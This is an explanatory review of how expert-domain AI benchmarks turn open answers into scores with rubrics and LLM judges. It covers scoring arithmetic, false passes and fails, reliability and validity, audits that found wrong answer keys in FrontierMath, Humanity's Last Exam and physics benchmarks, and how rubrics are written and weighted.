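# Reliability and validity of rubrics and LLM judges in expert-domain benchmarks refined with expert feedback

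## How an expert benchmark turns an open answer into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. If the tasks are multiple-choice questions, a few lines of code can mark the answers. But the work that practitioners in medicine, law and physics care about is rarely multiple-choice. When a doctor wants advice about a patient or a client wants a memo, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) replies with a page of prose or a derivation, and someone has to judge how good that reply is.

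Benchmarks for such fields use either an answer key or a rubric. An *answer key* gives the accepted answer or answers, which suits a physics problem with one final result. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually with points, which suits a medical reply or a legal memo. Each *criterion* is one line of the rubric, which an answer normally either meets or does not. An *item* consists of the question, its key or rubric, and anything else the marker needs. The marker is usually a *judge*, a second language model with its own prompt and settings that compares the answer with the key or rubric.

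### Why experts do not mark every answer

An obvious alternative is to have experts read the answers themselves. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, defines an open legal answer partly by the fact that no key can list every acceptable text. Two lawyers, for example, can argue soundly to opposite results. Marking therefore requires someone who knows the field well enough to recognise a good answer that nobody foresaw, and such people are scarce and expensive.

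In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours making about 3,070 judgements on answers to just 30 legal tasks. *JudgmentBench* values their time at $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgement. Assessing each new model would add to that cost.

Experts write down once what a good answer contains, and the judge can then apply that rubric to any number of answers. Writing rubrics takes time and money. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 evaluators spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, at about $29.50 each. Marking then costs almost nothing. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's health benchmark HealthBench, physicians spent about 80 hours writing and reviewing 80 cases. One of its judges then made 30,780 marks for $28.70, about a tenth of a cent each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 criteria to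 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to health questions, which would have taken a physician nearly 690 hours at one minute per criterion.

### From question to score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for law and finance that was built in fairly typical steps. 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work and on what clients bring them. For each question, the expert also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, each with a whole-number weight between −10 and +10. A negative weight marks something that a good answer should not contain. The designers hoped to make the weights less arbitrary by having the expert first pick one of six severity levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. A second expert reviewed and edited the draft. An independent expert then marked "agree" or "disagree" on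 each finished criterion, with 93.9% agreement.

Then the model under test answers the question, and the judge marks each criterion in turn as met or not met. Many benchmarks send each criterion to the judge in a separate request. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of marking, does so because a judge that rates several qualities at once tends to let its rating of one affect its rating of another.

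Ordinary code does the arithmetic. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, a benchmark of 65 questions about what medical trials show, computes the score of an answer as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{points for criteria met} - \text{penalties triggered})}{\text{all positive points available}}$$

Penalties appear only in the numerator, so a complete answer with no penalties scores exactly 1. The weights reflect a judgment about what matters. Gumus deducts 6 points for a source that the model invented or never retrieved, more than the 5 points it awards for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment effect right. Code, rather than the judge, checks for such sources by comparing the citations with the log of the model's searches.

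The benchmark's published score is the average over items, and often over several runs as well. It can depend on whether negative values are raised to zero before or after averaging. Suppose one answer meets no criterion and triggers a 4-point penalty on a 10-point rubric, for a raw score of −0.4, and a second answer scores 0.8. Gumus's formula raises the first score to zero before averaging, which gives 0.4. Akyürek and colleagues average first and then limit the result to the range from 0 to 1, which would give 0.2.

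### Who can see and change what

Experts can write or propose changes to the questions and rubrics they work on, but how much say they have differs a lot between benchmarks. Gumus used a script to draft the rubrics of *EvidenceAgentBench* from structured facts about published reviews. Physicians are now marking each criterion as keep, edit, delete or unsure, but the first version, from November 2026, included none of their decisions. The plan is for physicians to also grade 52 answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided.

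The *benchmark owner*, the group that maintains the items, the marking and the published scores, can see and change everything, including the choice of judge. Record-keeping is therefore important, because scores from before and after a correction come from different tests. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends numbering versions so that anyone can trace a result to the exact version that produced it. Gumus's protocol includes a log of every physician decision.

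The *evaluated developer* is the company or laboratory whose model the benchmark scores. It controls the model and can object to a mark, but it cannot alter the key. The benchmark's owner decides what the developer sees. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 of their questions with the rubrics, and kept a further private set to detect models that had trained on the public one. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, is less open. When Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to audit it in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they had no access to the official solutions and had to derive their own. Artificial Analysis, the firm whose CritPt scores they used, did not report marks for individual problems. Secrecy helps prevent models from scoring too high because they saw the answers in training, but it also keeps outsiders from finding a wrong answer in the key.

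### One item, marked twice

In an invented medical item, an adult who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has an ordinary tension headache and asks which painkiller to buy. The model recommends 1 g of paracetamol and describes the kind of sudden, severe headache that needs emergency care. It adds that ibuprofen is fine if the paracetamol does not help. That last suggestion is bad advice for someone on warfarin, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding.

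| Criterion | Points | Correct mark | Mark from a judge that misses the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol at 500 mg to 1 g per dose | +5 | met | met |
| Warns that regular use over several days can strengthen the effect of warfarin | +3 | not met | not met |
| Describes symptoms that need emergency care | +2 | met | met |
| Suggests ibuprofen or a similar anti-inflammatory drug | −4 | met | not met |
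| **Score** | | **3 of 10** | **7 of 10** |

"Met" on the penalty line means that the bad advice is present. The correct total is 5 + 2 − 4 = 3. If the judge wrongly marks that line "not met", the total rises to 7, and a reader who sees only the total can't detect the error.

### Four sources of a wrong score

The judge's error is a *judging mistake* because the question, the facts and the rubric are all sound, and the judge misapplies them. The same item can also go wrong in any of those three.

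The *question* may be flawed. Suppose the author had the warfarin in mind but left it out of the prompt. Ibuprofen is then ordinary advice for a headache, and the model loses points for ignoring something it could not have known. Ansari and colleagues found a real case in CritPt, where a problem required an energy to three decimal places but did not state a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four.

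The *key* may be wrong. A rubric's key is in its criteria, in this case the dose. If the author mistyped it as "50 mg to 100 mg", the model's correct dose fails the first criterion. The answer still earns 2 points and loses 4, and it scores zero instead of 3.

The *criterion* may be bad even though every fact in it is right. If the first line also required the interval between doses and the daily maximum, an answer with the right drug and dose but no interval would earn nothing on that line, the same as an answer that recommended no painkiller. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) checked medical rubrics for criteria that bundle several requirements in this way, criteria that are too rigid or too subjective, and missing criteria. A missing criterion is probably the hardest of these defects to notice, since there is no mark to draw attention to it.

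A bad criterion and a judging mistake are not always easy to tell apart. Gumus tested the rubrics of *EvidenceAgentBench* by sending the judge an empty answer, which should meet no criterion. On 14 of 30 items, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. One could blame the judge for this, but Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal, and the final check found no problems in any of the 745 criteria then in use.

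These faults can be common. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine six physics benchmarks and sort 308 apparent errors by a leading model, GPT-5.6-Sol. They traced 194 to a defective question or key, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model itself. These counts are not a fair sample of all marking, because on four of the benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt had failed, and on the other two they could not count grader errors because they lacked the original marks.

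### False fails and false passes

A *false fail* is a correct answer that is marked wrong. One of the physics problems required the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the key had √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, but the grader, a program that compares the form of two expressions without using a language model, awarded zero.

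A *false pass* is the opposite, a wrong answer that the marking counts as correct. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge marked three model-written legal judgments from an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. The LLM judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave each judgment 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. With a rubric, both kinds of error also happen on individual lines. The missed ibuprofen penalty, for example, is a false pass on one line of an answer that deserved part of its marks.

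False passes are harder to find than false fails. A developer has reason to complain only about false fails. An audit that starts from failed answers, as most of the physics audit did, will also miss false passes.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how little a score changes when the marker, the run or the sample of items changes. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports what people take the score to mean. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, defines validity in much the same way and reports that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of it for their benchmark.

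A score can be reliable but invalid. If the ibuprofen line were deleted from the rubric above, every competent judge would give the answer 7 out of 10 on every run. That score would be wrong every time as a measure of whether the advice is safe for this patient.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, show the same thing on real benchmarks. They planted a single error, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient must not take, in each of a set of answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. The judge then marked the original and altered answers against the same rubric, and on all three benchmarks the most common result was a tie. Ties were again the most common result when the researchers repeated part of the test with two other judges,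 so a more careful judge would probably not have solved the problem. The rubrics mostly had no criterion that the planted error would affect.

Clearer wording does not guarantee validity either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without using any human marks, and the judges came to agree more with one another but no more with people.

Two statistics are common in this literature. *Kappa* measures how far markers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, measures the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the markers. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The ICC for a single professor was .58, so roughly two fifths of the variation in one professor's grades did not come from differences between the essays.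 The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of .96. An LLM judge that matches one expert has therefore matched fairly noisy grades, which is a different test from matching a panel's average.

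## Finding flawed questions and wrong answer keys

Even a perfect judge gives the wrong mark when the key is wrong. Finding such errors requires rechecking the questions and keys, which takes a lot of skilled time in expert fields. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is an extreme case. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take days. Few benchmark owners can pay experts to solve everything again, so most audits start with a cheap method to pick out suspicious questions.

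### Flagging questions from the pattern of answers

The least laborious way to find flawed questions is to analyze models' marks, which doesn't require anyone to read the questions. The marks go in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, searched such tables for columns that don't fit with the rest.

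To decide what counts as fitting, they used an assumption behind most leaderboards, which is that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark can reveal about its ability. If so, one number θ is enough to describe each model. Truong and colleagues show that the chance of a correct answer must then have the form

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

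where $z_j$ is the difficulty of the question. Specialists in educational testing know this as the Rasch model. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of success, and on every question the chance rises with ability.

If more capable models are more likely to answer each question correctly, then across many models, success on one question should go with success on another. The covariance between scores on any two questions then can't be negative, provided that among equally capable models, success on one has no bearing on success on the other. A clearly negative covariance means that one of these assumptions is wrong or one of the two questions is flawed.

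A wrong key can easily cause this. Suppose 80 models answer a sound question and another question whose key is wrong:

| | Right on the sound question | Wrong on the sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the wrong key | 5 | 12 |
| Does not match the wrong key | 45 | 18 |

Most of the better models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while some of the weaker ones make the same mistake as the author of the key. Only 5 of the 50 better models match the key, compared with 12 of the 30 weaker ones, so the covariance is (5 × 18 − 12 × 45)/80², or −0.07. If the 45 better models that missed the key all had the true answer, along with 10 of the weaker ones, correcting the key would change the covariance to (45 × 20 − 10 × 5)/80², or +0.13.

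Truong and colleagues computed three statistics for each question, which should all be positive. The *item-total correlation* correlates the marks on one question with the models' total scores. The *scalability coefficient* compares the sum of the question's covariances with all the other questions to what chance would produce. The *tetrachoric correlation* is calculated for a pair of questions. It treats each right-or-wrong mark as showing which side of a cut-off a model falls on along a hidden continuous scale, and estimates the correlation between the two questions' scales. Averaging it over all the other questions gives one figure per question.

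They applied the tetrachoric version to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each, and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. Precision was highest on a benchmark where the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions (84%).

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many faulty questions went unflagged. To study these misses, Truong and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier researchers had labelled 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Their statistics found these questions faster than simpler methods did, but the rate of discovery dropped quickly after the most suspicious questions, and each statistic missed some that another caught. The reviewer also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier researchers had not labelled, so the list used for testing was incomplete.

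Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical benchmarks. In MedQA, which draws on medical board exams, some questions referred to missing images. In the clinical-knowledge part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, one answer key listed blood lactate as falling during intense exercise, when it actually rises. Other questions asked, for example, for the "second most common" condition without giving a place or year.

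Flagged questions need to be reviewed because sound questions can be flagged too. If a benchmark tests several skills, and models that are good at one tend to be bad at another, two sound questions can have a negative correlation. A flagged question can also have a problem other than a wrong answer key. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked for a scheming character who was a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", with "bird" as slang for a woman. The question was meant to test whether models would write a harmful stereotype, but models that did not know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better.

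Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a new or expensive benchmark will not have. The method also works only with answers marked right or wrong. They suggest that other statistical models could extend it to partial credit, which most rubrics give, but they have not yet done this.

On hard benchmarks, the statistics above also cannot flag questions that every model fails, because a column of zeros has no correlation with anything. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that 43% of the problems in the main private set were ones that no model had solved on any run up to October 2025.

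### Flagging with language models

A language model can attempt a question and compare its answer with the key. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model each question, its key and several models' answers. They asked it to decide whether the question was valid, name the type of any fault and give a short reason for a human to check. They reported a precision of 98% on the first 100 questions of GSM8K.

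About 30 of those 100 questions were faulty, nearly all because of the grading program. In one case, the program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to the cent. But these are school problems, which o1 can solve easily, and a model is a much weaker check on the answer key when it can't solve the problem.

Another approach is to look for questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

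That is a very good success rate, but it probably depends on using models that are far more capable than the questions require. The method also can't find a wrong key if the models make the same mistake as the key's author. Models sometimes share mistakes because they train on much of the same text.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly used repeated attempts on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Several models attempted each question eight times, and reviewers considered extreme disagreement with the answer key as one of several signals.

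Zhai and colleagues also compared models' self-reported confidence before and after the repairs. On questions with a faulty statement, every model's average confidence rose, by between 1.8 and 11.1 points on a 100-point scale. This increase supports the repairs as a group, but it is probably too small to identify individual faulty questions.

### What the expert reviewer does

An expert who reads the official solution before attempting the question can easily overlook its mistakes. On one HLE physics question, the reference solution reached the correct algebraic expression but got the final arithmetic wrong. A reviewer following the derivation could miss that error, but would see the mismatch if they had already worked out their own answer.

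For this reason, Ansari and colleagues, whose physics audit appeared in the previous section, asked reviewers on two of their six benchmarks to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. The two were CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and CritPt. Reviewers picked problems in their own subfield. After the outline, they checked the question, the solution and the final answer, and redid any numerical calculations. They repaired a flawed problem if they could defend the repair, and otherwise excluded it. For CritPt, they had to derive every solution themselves. Only one reviewer worked on each problem, so that reviewer's errors could end up in the new key, although the project team did look over the submissions.

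On the other four benchmarks, the reviewers were physics PhD students, who saw the question, the answer key, the model's answer and a preliminary AI review. This is quicker, but it loses the protection of having reviewers attempt the problem first.

The reviewers then had to decide what had caused each failure, in a fixed order:

1. If the question is badly posed or the key is wrong, the case is a benchmark error. A missing assumption counts only if the answer depends on it and a reader could not infer it from the question.
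2. If the question and key are sound and the model's answer is correct, allowing for equivalent formulas and conventions, the case is a grader error.
3. If the question and key are sound and the answer is wrong, the case is a model error.

Each case gets a single label, and a benchmark error takes precedence over the others. A model that gives a wrong answer to a question with a wrong key therefore does not appear among the model errors, so that column can undercount the model's mistakes. The results for GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, were:

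| Benchmark | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 failed, out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed, out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 failed, out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, passed or failed | 21 | unknown | 5 |

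On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, "failed" means the model failed up to five attempts in a row. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the model had only one attempt.

Most of the grader errors come from two benchmarks that use fixed programs to compare formulas. PHYBench's program scores an answer by how many edits separate its formula from the one in the key, so an equivalent formula can get zero, as happened with the rope problem in the previous section. PRISM-Physics's program rejected a four-part answer about a diver slowing down under water, although the reviewer wrote, "The two responses are identical."

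Some of the benchmark errors are equally obvious. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or timing data. The model answered that the time could not be determined, and was marked wrong because the answer key was 33 nanoseconds. In PHYBench, the answer key for a problem about two spacecraft was a long expression that simplifies to zero, which is the wrong answer.

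Two of the PhD students reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and chose the same label for 140 of them (71%). A third reviewer settled the remaining 56. In 34 of those, one student had blamed the question or key and the other had blamed the grader. In the other 22, one student had called the case a model error. Only 12 of all 250 cases ended up with that label, so the third reviewer must have rejected it in at least 10 of the 22. Both students saw the same AI-written review, which may have raised their rate of agreement.

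### Why FrontierMath's early error estimates were too low

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a bug in the program that checks answers. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but conservatively assumed an error rate of 10%.

Epoch AI then ran an AI-assisted review. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it said that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It waited for a full human review before publishing new scores. Version 2, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The rate was about the same for the hardest problems, Tier 4 (19 of 50), as for the main set, Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300).

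The 42% is higher than the third that the AI-assisted review had flagged by May. Either that review was still unfinished then, or the human reviewers found errors that the AI had missed.

The earlier 2% figure was far off because it counted only known errors, which Epoch AI collected as it came across them. For example, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two problems while testing versions of GPT-5.2 and had to give several models credit they had missed. The number of errors found this way depends mostly on how often someone has a reason to look, so it reveals little about how many remain. The 10% figure was also far off because it was a cautious round number that nobody had measured.

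There was also less reason to look for wrong keys when models were weaker. A model can be marked wrong because the key is wrong or because the problem is too hard for it, and difficulty is the obvious explanation when the problem would take a mathematician two days. In October 2025, the best model solved 29% of the main set in a single run. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 50%, still on the uncorrected version. As models improve, an answer that contradicts the key becomes a better reason to check the key, and models also become more useful as reviewers. The weakness of earlier models probably explains much of the delay in finding the errors, although Epoch AI has not tested this.

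Secrecy may also have contributed. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, so few outsiders could have checked the rest, apart from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to much of it.

The low estimates affected what people concluded about AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI guessed that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, however many attempts they had. It assumed another 10% were faulty and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. With 42% faulty instead of 10%, the two shares add up to more than 100%, leaving no remainder. This calculation is rough because models may have matched the key on some of the faulty problems, but it no longer supports the claim that a fifth of the benchmark was too hard.

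Epoch AI has since started to audit other people's benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced the project, Benchmark Reviews, in October.

### Repairing a question, removing it or leaving it unresolved

A benchmark owner who finds a faulty question can repair it or drop it. Repairing it keeps the benchmark's coverage but requires judging what the author meant to ask.

One CMT-Benchmark question listed four statements about a model of magnetism and asked which were correct. Whether the first was true depended on the number of dimensions and on how pairs of neighbouring atoms are counted, but the question specified neither. Ansari and colleagues specified both, made two of the other statements more precise, and changed the key from two correct statements to three. Their rule was to add only what the answer needs, without making the physics easier. They caution that scores before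 and after such repairs may not be strictly comparable, because the added detail can still help a model.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba set up a more elaborate procedure for checking Humanity's Last Exam after outside reviewers disputed many of its biology and chemistry answers. They split each item into the problem, the final answer and the *rationale*, or worked solution.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each part as valid or not. Models then made their eight attempts at the question, and Alibaba's own experts weighed the specialists' judgments and the models' attempts. They accepted an item without changes only if they saw no fault in its problem or answer and no serious ambiguity, and 668 items met this standard.

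The second stage was for items that looked faulty but repairable. Two independent teams each proposed a repair, working from the problem to the solution to the answer. Models generated further repairs and checked whether the results were stable. Alibaba's experts then chose one version or combined several, making the smallest changes that would correct the item without changing what it tested. This produced 1,143 revised items.

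One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the pieces is accepted if the same model does both jobs. The answer in the key was less than 1, because different routines on the chip can give slightly different numbers. But the question was about the algorithm, and in theory the share is exactly 1.

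The remaining 689 items, more than a quarter of the benchmark, stayed uncertain. Zhai and colleagues published them with notes on why each was in doubt and what kind of specialist might resolve it. Some may have no settled answer, and others may only have lacked a reviewer with the right expertise. Among the items that did not pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues judged over 92% of the mathematics problem statements valid but only 30% of the physics ones, and they marked most of the remaining physics statements as uncertain rather than wrong. Ansari and colleagues, who had reviewers for many subfields of physics, gave every HLE physics question they audited a definite label.

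Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale, so they are not a count of wrong marks. Normal HLE marking uses only the problem and the final answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the items where the problem or answer changed, and by 10 points on the full set. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the problem or answer must have changed in about a quarter of the scored questions. The other models' results give similar fractions.

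### What correction does to scores and rankings

Ansari and colleagues ran three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before and after their corrections. The scores are average accuracy in percent over four attempts, except that the earlier CritPt scores come from Artificial Analysis and average five:

| Benchmark | Number of questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
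| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

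These increases are large, but the set of questions changed between the two scores, and on most of the benchmarks the grader changed too. On the first four, the auditors simply dropped the faulty questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run.

Dropping questions could account for the entire rise in the model's HLE-Physics score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score corresponds to about 96 correct answers out of 202. If all of those were among the 116 questions that remained, the score would be 82%. On PHYBench, the same calculation gives a score of only about 30%. Nearly all of the increase there came from using a language-model judge instead of the program that compares formulas.

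CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. The auditors repaired 29 questions, dropped only one, and used the same judge throughout, so most of GPT-5.6-Sol's 26-point rise must come from the repairs.

GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited CritPt problems, with their original wording, when the physicists graded its answers against their own solutions. Even if it had failed all 14 other problems, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the published 32.3%. The physicists did not have the official solutions, so they could not tell whether wrong answer keys or an overly strict grader caused the difference. Anthropic, which developed one of the tested models, reached a similar result. It obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and Fable 5.1, a later version of its model, scored 88.4% on the corrected set.

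Corrections usually raise every model's score and often leave the rankings largely unchanged. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the FrontierMath errors as "small but critical" and reports that all models scored higher after the corrections, while their rankings stayed similar. Fable 5 came first on version 2, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4. Comparing this result with GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the old version doesn't measure the effect of the audit, because both the model and the questions differ.

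Zhai and colleagues report gains of 7.8 to 11.5 points for seven models on Humanity's Last Exam. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that a tie for fourth place was broken. One of the seven is Alibaba's own, but its gain of 8.2 points was not unusual.

On other benchmarks, revision changed the models' ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark's revision and second from the top after it. Leading models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly, so faulty questions can account for much of the small difference between their scores. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last of the three models to first. The old grading program was sensitive to how a model wrote its formulas, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others. However, the final gaps on PHYBench are small, and the auditors chose which questions to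 drop by looking only at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures.

With most of the faulty questions gone, the remaining failures give a better idea of what a model can't do. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong in at least three of four attempts. It often got the physics right but answered a slightly different question. In one problem, it correctly found the three numbers whose sum was the answer (48, 16 and 128), but added up their reciprocals on all four attempts.

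## Writing and revising a rubric

Even when a question is sound, two experts who agree on every fact can write rubrics that give the same open-ended answer very different scores. Each expert has to decide how finely to divide the answer into criteria, how many points each criterion is worth, how to score a mistake caused by an earlier one, and whether some errors should fail the whole answer.

### Criteria for one item or for every item

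A rubric can apply the same general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, to every question, or it can list what a good answer to a specific question contains. The evidence mostly favours criteria written for each question. Nagl reports that when language models graded German criminal-law exams without a sample solution or a rubric, their grades barely correlated with the human grades.

In a later test, GPT-5 graded 71 take-home exams in criminal law and 16 mock exams in public law. Its agreement with the human graders was measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Without a sample solution or grading scheme, kappa was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With both, it was 0.60 and 0.91. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. However, the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders.

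General criteria can work if the judge has another source for what a particular answer should contain, such as a reference solution. On another set of German legal cases, a judge used a reference solution to mark answers on ten general criteria, and its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average grade of three experts.

Many benchmarks mix criteria written for a single item with criteria shared across items. Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, physicians wrote 35,028 for individual conversations. The other 6,152 came from a list used across many conversations.

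Gumus instead uses the same rubric template for every item in *EvidenceAgentBench*, filling in that item's patients, treatment, outcomes and size of effect. One line, for example, deducts 3 points if the answer presents an effect as proven or as much more certain than the published review does. The template makes scores easier to compare across items, because the same achievement always earns the same points. It works because all the questions have the same form, which is not true of most medical or legal benchmarks.

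### Met-or-not-met marks and longer scales

Markers agree more often on a yes-or-no criterion than on a scale with many levels. Part of the reason is that a clear yes-or-no question is easier to answer, but part of it is simple arithmetic. Suppose two experts mark five answers from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Both, with a pass mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | fail |
| B | 4 | 3 | fail |
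| C | 6 | 7 | pass |
| D | 7 | 9 | pass |
| E | 9 | 8 | pass |

The experts never give the same number, so their exact agreement is 0%. If they report only pass or fail, it is 100%, although neither has changed their mind. Coarser marks raised agreement here by removing the small disagreements, but they also removed a real difference, since both experts thought E was better than C. In the extreme case, a criterion that every answer meets produces perfect agreement but doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

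Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when they tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels. On those four, it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. One of them, naturalness, had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64), but the two kappas are not directly comparable because the one for naturalness gives partial credit for near misses.

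Counting near misses as agreement is another way to make marks coarser. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that talk to patients, scores conversations from 1 to 5. Its main measure counts the judges and clinicians as agreeing if their scores differ by no more than 1. Two whole-number scores picked at random would meet that standard 52% of the time.

The choice of grading scale can affect how closely LLM judges agree with human graders. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All three scales allowed fractions, so a shorter scale was not necessarily coarser. The average human and average model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. Since 0–10 did worse than 0–100, the number of levels can't fully explain the difference. The best scale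 also varied between benchmarks, and the tasks were general, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so there is no strong reason to expect the same result with medical or legal answers.

Even a yes-or-no criterion needs more than two possible results. Nagl would keep "not met" separate from "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed", because only the first is a fault in the answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, instead counts a criterion as unmet if the judge's output is unreadable. This rule is simple and can't inflate a score, but it can lower the evaluated model's score because of the judge's mistakes.

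### Weights and penalties

A criterion's effect on the final score depends on both its points and the number of other criteria in its rubric. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, the number of HealthBench criteria per answer ranges from 2 to 48. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the official HealthBench score counts every conversation equally, however many criteria it has. If all criteria carried the same positive points, an error in one criterion of a two-criterion rubric would affect the final score 24 times as much as the same error in a 48-criterion rubric.

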